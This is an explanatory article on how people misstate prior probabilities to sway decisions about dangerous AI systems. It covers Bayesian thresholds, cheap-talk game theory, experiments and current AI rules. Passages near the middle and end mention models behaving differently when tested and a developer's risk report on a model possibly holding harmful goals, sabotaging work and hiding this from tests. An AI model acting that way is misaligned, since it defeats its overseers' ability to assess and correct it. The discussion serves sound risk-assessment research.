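# Strategic exaggeration of prior probabilities in decisions about AI danger

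## How does a stated prior change a verdict of danger?

Strategic exaggeration of a prior probability means stating a probability higher or lower than one believes it to be, in order to influence a decision that depends on it. People can do this whenever a decision-maker has to ask them how likely something is and they care what the decision will be. This is often the case in decisions about dangerous AI systems, because the people who know enough to estimate the probability of danger may work for the company that built the system or campaign for tighter limits on such systems, and so stand to gain or lose from the decision.

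A prior probability, or prior, is the probability someone gives to a system being dangerous before counting the evidence at hand, such as the result of a safety test. A reporter is anyone whose number enters the decision, and a stated prior is the number the reporter hands over, which may differ from what the reporter believes. The decision-maker then revises the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for learning from evidence. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable it is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. The arithmetic is simplest in odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

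$$\text{posterior odds of danger} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The posterior is the probability after counting the evidence. It depends on the prior multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so an error in the prior changes the result as much as an equal error in the evidence.

### The danger threshold

To get from a probability to a verdict, the decision-maker also needs to know how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let $c_R$ be the cost of restricting a system that is in fact safe, and $c_A$ the cost of releasing (accepting) one that is in fact dangerous. If the probability of danger is $p$, restricting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_R$ and releasing has an expected cost of $p\,c_A$. Restricting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when $p\,c_A \geq (1-p)\,c_R$, which rearranges to

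$$p \geq \frac{c_R}{c_R + c_A}.$$

The right-hand side is the danger threshold, which depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of language models in emergency triage, illustrates the formula. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the model should refer any patient whose chance of an emergency exceeds about one in eleven. Reversing the ratio raises the cutoff to ten in eleven.

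Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived threshold probabilities for a physician choosing whether to withhold treatment, test further or treat at once, and counted the physician's own estimate of the probability of disease among the main factors in that choice. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the treatment threshold as $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with $B$ in place of $c_A$ and $H$ in place of $c_R$.

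The threshold requires the probability and the costs to be independent of each other, and this condition carries over to AI. When doctors define a disease by the outcomes that treatment should prevent, they count the harm twice, once in the probability and once in the cost. A rule for AI systems could go wrong in much the same way if one reporter takes "dangerous" to mean "could help someone do serious harm" and another takes it to mean "will cause a catastrophe". The threshold only makes sense if all reporters give a probability for the same thing and $c_A$ is the cost of that thing.

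### Five reporters

Suppose releasing a dangerous system is 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_A = 19$, the danger threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Five people report priors on the same system. Their honest priors are 1% and 2% for two people who work for developers, 4% for an independent assessor, and 10% and 20% for two advocates of restriction. How a decision-maker should pool these priors is a separate problem, so for now we consider each one on its own.

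Now add a safety test. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which tests language models on code review, uses artificial evidence of known reliability: a warning appears with probability $q$ when the code is bad, and an all-clear appears with probability $q$ when it is good. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then $q/(1-q)$ and that of an all-clear is $(1-q)/q$. A test that is right five times in six therefore has likelihood ratios of 5 and 1/5. Applied to the five honest priors, it gives these probabilities and verdicts:

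| Reporter | Honest prior | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1% (release) | 4.8% (release) | 0.2% (release) |
| Developer | 2% (release) | 9.3% (restrict) | 0.4% (release) |
| Assessor | 4% (release) | 17.2% (restrict) | 0.8% (release) |
| Advocate | 10% (restrict) | 35.7% (restrict) | 2.2% (release) |
| Advocate | 20% (restrict) | 55.6% (restrict) | 4.8% (release) |

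Before the test, the five priors lead to different verdicts. After an all-clear, they all lead to release, and after a warning, all but one lead to restriction. So as long as everybody is honest, one fairly ordinary test removes nearly all the disagreement.

It takes very little dishonesty to unsettle it again. After a warning, the developer who believes 2% can turn "restrict" into "release" by stating 1%. After an all-clear, the advocate who believes 20% can turn "release" into "restrict" by stating 21%. (Whether either of them would want to depends on the costs they themselves attach to the two errors, which need not match the official ones.)

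### How a prior trades against evidence

The same arithmetic gives the prior at which the verdict changes. Without evidence, that prior is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 divides the required odds by five, giving 1 to 95, or about 1%. A likelihood ratio of 1/5 multiplies them by five, giving 5 to 19, or about 21%.

A tenfold misstatement of the prior odds therefore cancels tenfold evidence. If the developer who believes 2% gets a warning from a stronger test, with a likelihood ratio of 10, the honest posterior is about 17%, well above the threshold. If the developer divides the prior odds by ten and states 0.2%, the posterior is 2%, as if there had been no test. An advocate can do the reverse. From an honest prior of 10%, an all-clear with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 lowers the probability of danger to about 1%. If the advocate multiplies the prior odds by ten,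 the posterior stays at 10% and the system stays restricted.

A developer who states a 2% prior as 0.2% and an advocate who states a 10% prior as about 53% both change the odds by a factor of about ten. In percentages, the developer's change is less than two points, while the advocate's is about 43. An exaggeration near zero can therefore have an enormous effect but look like a rounding difference, which is a reason to compare stated priors in odds.

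Someone reporting a prior can shift it tenfold by moving a decimal point, while a tenfold shift in belief from testing can require hundreds or even tens of thousands of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, examines red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur calculates how much a run of test prompts with no harmful output should shift belief towards safety. The calculation compares a model that misbehaves at a given rate with one that misbehaves half as often, and it treats the prompts as roughly independent trials. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, a tenfold shift takes 458 clean prompts. If it is one in ten thousand, the same shift takes 46,049.

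Kaur's rule for deployment shows how directly the stated number can stand in for testing. The rule permits release once the likelihood ratio of the evidence falls to

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

or below, where $L$ is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay and $O_0$ is the prior odds of danger. In Kaur's own example a regulator sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds, so $\tau$ is 1/100, and the developer has to show 915 clean prompts at the one-in-a-hundred rate. Start from prior odds of 1 to 10 instead and the requirement drops to 458. Start from 1 to 100, a prior of about 1%, and $\tau$ equals 1: the model passes with no testing at all.

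A prior can also affect which test the decision-maker chooses. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) models someone who pays for a warning signal before deciding whether to protect against a loss. If the buyer is risk-neutral and acts on the signal, each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the signal's value in proportion to the probability of safety, and each extra point of misses lowers it in proportion to the probability of danger. In the example of the five reporters, an extra point of false alarms lowers the value about 2.6 times as much as an extra point of misses under the 2% prior. Under the 20% prior, the extra misses lower it nearly five times as much as the extra false alarms. A decision-maker who accepts a low stated prior will therefore tend to choose a test that rarely raises the alarm, and then apply the same low prior again when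 interpreting its result.

People who decide by intuition may respond less to the prior than the formula implies. When Ugarov and colleagues ran the set-up as a laboratory experiment with 207 subjects, the amounts they would pay for a signal did not adjust fully to the prior. The pattern was consistent with a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses alike. The experiment measured willingness to pay for a signal, not verdicts of danger, but it suggests that a misstated prior has the most effect when someone explicitly calculates with it.

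### Why the prior is the easiest input to misstate

The verdict depends on the costs, the likelihood ratio and the prior. A decision-maker can fix the costs and publish them before hearing from any reporter. Testers can measure at least part of the likelihood ratio. Kaur proposes trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, to see how often the test reveals it. The resulting likelihood ratio would still be far from certain, because it is harder to estimate how often the test flags an acceptable model, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

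The prior can't be checked against a record of outcomes, because a particular system is either dangerous or not, and there is no long series of similar systems with known outcomes in which to count the dangerous ones. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance and less from randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. One face certainly has a star on it, and four faces could have one. A reasonable answer is 1/6 if the question is how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 if the question is whether a star could come up. Both answers are honest, but the second is four times the first. Under Kaur's template for reporting test results, laboratories would publish the prior odds they used, so readers could see the number but would still have no way to check it.

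Honest opinions also vary so widely that an exaggerated prior does not stand out. The available surveys cover catastrophe from AI in general, not from one system, so they are only a rough guide to the priors a rule would receive. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), cites one prominent researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. For its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200, compared with a factor of 25 between the highest and lowest of the five reporters above. A tenfold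 exaggeration would fit easily within the gap between the two groups.

The numbers also depend on how the bad outcome is defined and who is asked. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but 100 billion dollars of damage was enough to count as a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 attendees at a March 2026 Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI gave a median of 70% for existential risk after the talk.

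Sorting reporters by their record on resolved questions has so far been of little help to decision-makers. A 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk gathered 169 people, including superforecasters (generalists with proven records) and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate.

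### Exaggeration and sincere disagreement

If a developer states a prior of 1% and the decision-maker finds it suspiciously low, the developer may still sincerely believe it. People with different priors can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot go on disagreeing once their conclusions are common knowledge, but the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

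The developer may instead believe 1% because 1% is convenient. This is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a certain verdict shapes a belief that the developer then reports truthfully. Something similar may affect forecasts of AI risk even where no verdict is at issue. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, studied the 2022 tournament and found that four months of debate, with incentives to share good arguments, barely changed either side's views. They think this would be odd for ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less odd for people who look for confirming evidence when the risk of an embarrassing correction is remote. People can look for confirmation without having a financial stake, so the finding does not show that money influences beliefs.

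A stated prior may also be an honest mistake. Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and the wording of the question can affect their answers more than anything else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

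Exaggeration differs from all of these because the reporter believes one number and states another in order to move the decision. The decision-maker sees only the stated number. In the running example, a stated 1% could come from the developer who believes 1% or from the one who believes 2% and understates it after a warning, and it has the same effect on the decision in both cases.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) models two people who share the same interests and attitude to risk, and differ only in how likely they think some event is. A planner averages their reports and acts on the result. If one believes 45% and the other 55%, in equilibrium they report 0% and 100%. They report the same figures if they believe 5% and 95%, so the planner cannot tell a small disagreement from a large one, even though the two people know each other's beliefs.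 Neither has a private stake. Each exaggerates because they sincerely believe the other is wrong, so a report can reflect both sincere disagreement and exaggeration.

A person's employer is also an unreliable guide to whether their stated prior is honest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risks of existential catastrophe of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies kept building AI. Those figures would be hard to explain if developers always understated the risk. But a high number given in an interview would not trigger any restriction. To separate exaggeration from honest belief, a decision-maker would need to compare what the same person says about the same system when the answer has consequences and when it has none.

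## Who gains by misstating a prior, and when?

Nobody needs to lie to get a verdict that honesty would have brought anyway. The danger threshold of 5% comes from the official costs of the two errors, and a reporter may bear quite different costs. A developer loses revenue when the decision-maker restricts a safe system, while much of the harm from a dangerous system falls on other people. An advocate may care intensely about that harm and lose almost nothing from a needless restriction. If $k_R$ is the cost a reporter attaches to a needless restriction and $k_A$ the cost that reporter attaches to a dangerous release, the derivation of the danger threshold gives each reporter a private threshold:

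$$t = \frac{k_R}{k_R + k_A}$$

The reporter wants restriction when their own probability of danger is at least $t$, and release when it is lower. Suppose for now that the decision-maker hears from only one reporter, expects no further evidence, and applies the 5% rule to the reporter's stated probability. If the reporter's belief is above both $t$ and 5%, or below both, an honest report produces the verdict the reporter wants. A reporter who cares only about the verdict therefore gains by lying only when their belief falls between $t$ and 5%.

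### Where lying pays

A developer who considers a needless restriction and a dangerous release equally bad has a private threshold of 50%. If the developer believes the probability of danger is 8%, and each error is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.92 under restriction and 0.08 under release. Honestly stating 8% leads to restriction, but stating anything below 5% leads to release and reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.84. A developer who believed 3% would have no reason to understate it, because honesty would lead to release, and neither would one who believed 60%, who would want the restriction too.

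Now take an advocate who thinks a dangerous release 199 times as bad as a needless restriction, which gives a private threshold of 0.5%. The advocate believes 2%. An honest report leads to release, at an expected cost of 3.98 on the advocate's own scale, against 0.98 for restriction. Stating 5% or more therefore saves 3. (The advocate's 3 and the developer's 0.84 are on different scales, so they don't show who is more tempted.)

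Evidence moves the range of priors in which lying pays. With the test from the earlier example, which is right five times in six, the ranges are:

| Reporter | No test | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, private threshold 50% | 5% to 50% | 1.04% to 16.7% | 20.8% to 83.3% |
| Advocate, private threshold 0.5% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.10% to 1.04% | 2.5% to 20.8% |

If the two developers and two advocates among the five reporters have these private thresholds, and each in turn is the only one to report, none of them gains by lying before the test. The developer whose prior is 2% gains by lying after a warning, and both advocates gain by lying after an all-clear.

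All this assumes that the reporter already knows the test result. If the reporter has to state a prior first, the best lie is not the most extreme one. The developer wants the rule to restrict a system exactly when the true posterior odds reach 1 to 1, but the rule does so when the stated posterior odds reach 1 to 19. Dividing the prior odds by 19 makes the two conditions coincide for every possible test result, so a belief of 8% becomes a stated prior of about 0.46%. If the developer stated a lower prior, the rule might release a system after a warning strong enough that the developer would want it restricted. The advocate multiplies the odds by 199/19, or about 10.5, and states a belief of 2% as 17.6%.

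*Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) studies this kind of conflict when several people hold private information. In its basic model, two committee members must accept or reject a hypothesis. Each has private evidence, a prior and a personal weight for how bad each kind of error would be. The prior and the weights combine into one ratio, and only that ratio affects what a member does. So a developer who accepts the official weights but sincerely puts the odds of danger 19 times lower than the decision-maker does would want the same verdicts as one who shares the decision-maker's prior and has a private threshold of 50%. If the members' ratios differ at all, honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) under any fixed rule that responds to small changes in both reports.

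### Exaggerating to offset the others

Someone reporting a probability can accept the official costs and still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the decision-maker averages three reports and releases the system if the average is below 5%. Two developers state 1% and 2%, and an advocate believes the figure is 10%. If all three report honestly, the average is 4.3% and the system is released. If the advocate accepts the 5% threshold but thinks the developers are wrong, the advocate will see release as an error and can prevent it by stating 12%. If the advocate expects both developers to state 0%, the figure needed rises to 15%. Chambers and colleagues describe two people with identical interests who report 0% and 100% for the same reason.

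*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) gives the example of a company board that asks several members to each score a project on one aspect, such as cost or risk, and then averages the scores. Supporters inflate their scores and opponents deflate theirs. Supporters inflate further because they expect opponents to deflate, which the paper calls counter-exaggeration. Under averaging, this can continue until the scores reach the ends of the permitted scale.

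Reporters are less inclined to offset others who they think know something useful. In Li and colleagues' committee model, a member whose single vote can settle the matter demands stronger evidence before casting it than when deciding alone, because the other member's vote also carries information. But if one member becomes more inclined to reject, the other lowers their bar for acceptance, and the first then raises their own further. As a result, they disagree in more cases than their underlying preferences would explain. Reporters on AI danger often disagree more about priors than about test results, so they may see little to learn from each other's numbers and much to offset.

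### A listener who expects bias

A regulator who knows that the developer wants release would not take 0.46% at face value. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which an informed sender reports to a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the true number lies in. Under further assumptions, the closer their preferences are, the more the receiver learns. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

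A small example shows why exact reports break down. Suppose a level of danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match it, and the advocate wants them stricter by 0.1. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the advocate would add 0.1. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the advocate would add 0.2, and so on. A vaguer pair of messages, "low" and "high", can survive. Let "low" mean below some cut-off $x$. The regulator's best replies are the midpoints of the two ranges, $x/2$ and $(1+x)/2$. An advocate who observes exactly $x$ must find the two replies equally good, so the strictness that advocate wants, $x + 0.1$, must lie halfway between them:

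$$x + 0.1 = \frac{2x+1}{4}, \qquad x = 0.3$$

"Low" then covers 0 to 0.3 and "high" covers 0.3 to 1. If the advocate's bias were 0.25 or more, no such cut-off would exist and the messages would carry no information. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that full revelation is possible when interests coincide, but that the receiver does no better than with meaningless talk when interests are exactly opposed.

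When the regulator's only options are restriction and release, the developer's stated prior conveys even less detail. A developer who wants release will state any number that leads to it, so a regulator who understands this learns no more from 0.01% than from 4.9%, since both lead to release. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their model. They find that if only one party has private information, that party can convey at most two categories, because nothing it says about the strength of its evidence is credible.

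The regulator may disregard even "allow". Suppose it thinks the developer's belief is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 8% or 60%, and would adopt that belief if it knew it. A developer with a private threshold of 50% says "allow" in the first three cases, where the average probability of danger is 3.7%, low enough for the regulator to follow the advice. If the 8% were 20%, the average would be 7.7%, and the regulator would restrict the system whatever the developer said, even if the developer believed 1%. The developer is always convincing when it says "restrict", because that means it believes the probability is at least 50%. An advocate with a private threshold of 0.5% is convincing for the same kind of reason when it says "allow", since its belief must then be below 0.5%.

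Discounting harms honest reporters. A regulator who expects developers to divide their odds by 19 can multiply the stated odds by 19 to recover the belief. But if a developer believes 1% and honestly states 1%, the regulator infers 16%, so the developer must understate its odds for the regulator to infer 1%.

A rule that takes reports at face value avoids this problem but not the original one, since the developer who believes 8% can state 0.46% and get every verdict they want. Rausser and colleagues point out that many institutions average reports mechanically because their ground rules require them to be passive. A regulator might have good reason to do the same, since adjusting each number for its author's suspected motives would invite constant dispute. But if the formula is published, each reporter can work out exactly how far to exaggerate.

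### What people do in the laboratory

In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson tested how people handle advice from two biased senders, using 249 students at New York University. In each group of three, two senders saw a randomly chosen point on each of two circles and recommended a position on each circle to a receiver, who chose for the group. Everyone knew the senders' biases. A player earned $20 if the receiver chose that player's ideal point, and $8 less for each 45 degrees away from it, with a minimum of $5. In every version of the game, a receiver could in theory work out both points exactly by combining the recommendations from both circles.

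In the easiest version, each sender was unbiased on one circle and wanted the choice to be 60 degrees off on the other. Receivers achieved 77% of the possible improvement over having no information. In an intermediate version they achieved 56%. In the hardest version, the senders' biases were 45 degrees each, in opposite directions on one circle and in the same direction on the other, and receivers achieved 39%. Receivers found the exact truth in 58 of 240 choices in the easiest version and once in 665 choices in the other two.

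Most senders exaggerated in the direction of their bias. In the easiest version, they added about 50 degrees on the circle where they wanted 60, and almost nothing where they were unbiased. In the hardest version, they added about 61 degrees on the circle where their biases were opposed, although they wanted only 45. Vespa and Wilson attribute at least part of the extra exaggeration to receivers' behavior. When the senders' biases were opposed, most receivers averaged the two recommendations, usually giving more weight to the less biased sender, which gives senders a reason to exaggerate more. When both senders were biased in the same direction, 51% of receivers in the intermediate version and 62% in the hardest took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a roughly fixed amount. Many of the rest still averaged. After ten extra rounds of practice, most receivers still did not use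 the information from one circle to correct the other.

The experiment used positions on circles and a sliding choice, whereas a verdict on an AI system involves a probability and a yes-or-no decision. Discounting was also easier for receivers than it would be for a regulator, because they knew the exact direction and size of each sender's bias. Even so, they extracted well under half of the available information in the hardest version. According to Vespa and Wilson's summary, earlier experiments with one sender found that senders were more honest and receivers more trusting than the theory predicts, so some reporters would probably tell the truth even when they could gain by lying.

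### When the two sides start from different priors

The basic cheap-talk model gives the sender and the receiver the same prior, but in disputes about AI danger they often have different ones. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that each of two people with different priors expects more informative evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own prior. In the earlier example, the advocate who believes 20% expects the test to move the developer from 2% to 3.1% on average. The developer expects it to move the advocate from 20% to 13.9% on average, so both can sincerely welcome testing.

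The theorem also implies that a sender who has persuaded a listener of something false should expect later evidence to weaken that belief. In one of their models, where larger falsehoods reduce the sender's payoff more, Kartik and colleagues show that better outside evidence makes the sender falsify less and reveal more. The result requires a sender whose payoff rises in proportion to the listener's belief, and they give examples in which it reverses under other payoffs, so it is not a strong argument for better safety tests when a verdict of danger depends on a threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a developer gains nothing by lowering the probability from 20% to 6%, but gets the full benefit by lowering it from 6% to 4.9%. Under the mechanical rule, the developer's best stated prior is 0.46% whether the test is good or poor, although with a better test the lie changes the verdict less often.

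Disagreement can also lead advisers to gather more evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who has the same preferences as the decision-maker but a different opinion. The adviser conceals some of what they learn, but also works harder to learn it because they want to persuade. An earlier version, *Opinions as incentives* (2007), concludes that a decision-maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with them at least somewhat. A regulator who consulted only like-minded people would hear less exaggeration but might get less evidence.

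### What holds exaggeration back

Reputation is the most obvious restraint, but it works poorly even where the truth eventually comes out. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to look well informed. The evaluator compares the expert's report with what happens. Honest reporting still fails in almost every version of the model. In the paper's main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everybody already expects, because an extreme prediction is likely to look badly informed. When experts know their own ability and the evaluator expects them to state their beliefs honestly, they exaggerate instead.

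The truth about an AI system's danger may never come out. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that states its confidence to a user, who learns how good the agent is only after delegating a task to it. The agent therefore weighs immediate reward against future reputation. Verdicts of danger have a similar asymmetry. If an advocate persuades the decision-maker to restrict a system by exaggerating its danger, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, whereas a developer who successfully exaggerates its safety gets it put into use, where people can at least see if it fails.

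Even a disaster would be weak evidence that the developer had lied, because it is only about 1.6 times as probable under the developer's true belief of 8% as under the stated 4.9%. People would no doubt blame the developer, but they would also blame one who had honestly believed 4.9% and been unlucky. Somebody must also find it worthwhile to check. In the game-theoretic model in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), commentators stop reporting accurately when errors do little damage to their reputation and accurate reports bring little benefit, and unsafe development then increases.

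Internal documents can expose a lie that outcomes would not. If staff wrote 8% in an internal email but the company told the regulator 4.9%, the company would have to explain the difference. Kartik and colleagues cite, as an example of the penalty for concealment, the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If lying saves the developer 0.84 times the cost of a needless restriction and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the penalty would have to be at least 8.4 times that cost to deter the lie. But Honda had received claims, whereas a belief need not leave any record, and staff who expect a court to read their estimates may stop writing them down.

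The number of informed people also matters. Kartik and colleagues study another model, in which senders cannot lie but can withhold evidence. They find that when withholding is a burden to the sender, each sender discloses more if the others do. A former employee who might speak up would then add information and also make the developer more candid. If disclosing is the burden instead, for instance because it takes time or outside experts, each sender discloses less when the others disclose more, and an extra sender can leave the decision-maker worse off.

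Legal liability for harm can lower the developer's private threshold. If a dangerous release cost the developer 19 times as much as a needless restriction, the threshold would fall to 5% and the reason to lie would disappear. The developer who believes 8% would become honest once a dangerous release cost 11.5 times as much. Liability for what a developer knew could have the opposite effect, because a high estimate on file could later serve as evidence of recklessness. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours for those who disclose risks, who may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. It would be sensible to hold developers liable for the harm their systems cause but not for having reported the risk, though courts may find the two hard to separate.

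### When the incentives run the other way

A developer can also gain by overstating danger. Suppose the restriction would apply to every company's systems and would hurt competitors more. If the restriction is needless, the developer loses 1 in sales but gains 0.99 because rivals have to withdraw, for a net loss of 0.01. If it still loses 1 from a dangerous release, its private threshold is about 1%, below the official 5%. A developer who believes theprior is 2% therefore gains by stating 5% or more. If the benefit from shutting out rivals exceeded the lost sales, the developer would want restriction however safe the system was. A developer can also gain by stating a high number when no restriction depends on it, for example if investors take danger as a sign of capability.

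Advocates can have reasons to sound moderate. An advocate who believes the probability is 20% gets the same verdict by stating 8% if theirs is the only report and no test will follow. The lower number may also make the advocate look less extreme. Ottaviani and Sørensen predict this kind of shading from experts who want to seem well informed. An advocate who expects many decisions might also give moderate numbers in minor cases to earn trust, then exaggerate in a major one.

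A regulator who corrects for bias therefore has to know whether each reporter overstates or understates the danger. Multiplying every developer's stated odds by 19 would undo the lie of the developer who turned 8% into 0.46%. But it would also raise the figure from the developer who believes 2% and states 5% to keep rivals out to 50%.

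## Where do stated probabilities enter decisions about AI?

A regulator can multiply a developer's odds by 19 only if the developer states them. The main rules for advanced AI, which are the European Union's code of practice, the state laws of California and New York, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not require a numerical probability that a particular system is dangerous. They do call for judgements that depend on such a probability, but developers mostly give those judgements in words, which makes the prior behind them harder to find.

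### What the laws ask for

The EU comes closest to asking for a numerical probability. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its safety chapter. Developers who sign the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from their most capable models. The estimate may be a percentage or a label such as "unlikely".

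Under Commitment 4, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, the developer, as signatory, also sets the criteria for acceptable risk, judges whether the model's risks meet them, and decides whether to proceed. The same developer therefore states the prior, sets the danger threshold and applies it. It has to justify its criteria and leave a safety margin, but the criteria are normally tiers of capability (what the model can do) rather than probabilities of harm.

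California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It sets numerical thresholds for the harm but describes the required probability only as "material". The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Of these rules, this comes closest to a ban on exaggerated priors, but it does not apply to advocates and would be hard to enforce against a developer that left no record of its private belief.

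The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so somebody would have had to judge how probable the harm was. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, instead requires publication and reporting, as California does.

### What the companies ask of themselves

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules, so it is unsurprising that the companies also describe risk in words rather than probabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability and sets thresholds in each. A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that OpenAI's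 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as stronger than before. OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it published a separate document on complying with the California law and the EU Code. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework that August.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure, with "critical capability levels" and a review of the safety case when a model reaches one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

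Using capability as the trigger has an advantage, because testers can check at least some of what a model can do. But a capable model is dangerous only if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully by itself, and the safeguards fail. The probability of these events enters the decision when someone judges whether an argument is strong or a risk is small enough.

### A prior inside a risk report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives the prior its own heading. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and covers, among other things, the possibility that the model has harmful goals and sabotages the company's work. Anthropic claims that any model trained by its current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals, that tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them, and that the model is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from those tests.

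Anthropic lists the first claim under "Prior expectations", and it is a prior in the sense used here. The other two claims supply the evidence, which consists of a clean result and a judgment about how often a dangerous model would produce one. Anthropic concludes that the chance of such goals is "very low".

The probability implied by Anthropic's wording depends on what "relatively unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33% and "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. Suppose Anthropic's words mean the top of those ranges and a safe model always passes the tests. Multiplying the prior odds of about 1 to 2 by 1/10 gives odds of about 1 to 20, or a probability just under the 5% danger threshold in the running example. If "relatively unlikely" means 10% and "very unlikely" means 1%, the probability is about 0.1%. Anthropic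 endorses neither reading, and the 5% threshold is not its own. Still, the two readings give probabilities that differ by a factor of about forty, so a developer who wanted to shade a prior could do it by leaving the words undefined.

Anthropic does give reasons for its prior. People had used its earlier models widely without seeing signs of such goals, and its researchers had found it hard to produce a model with coherent harmful goals even when they tried. Anthropic also considered its training tasks too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, it had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and it used the scores to help set the prior. None was above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of environments.

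Anthropic acknowledges that the argument from experience works only while each new model resembles a predecessor that people have watched in use. In effect, the posterior for one model becomes the prior for the next, so an early mistake can survive until something contradicts it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) again has a "Background expectations" section that covers experience with prior models.

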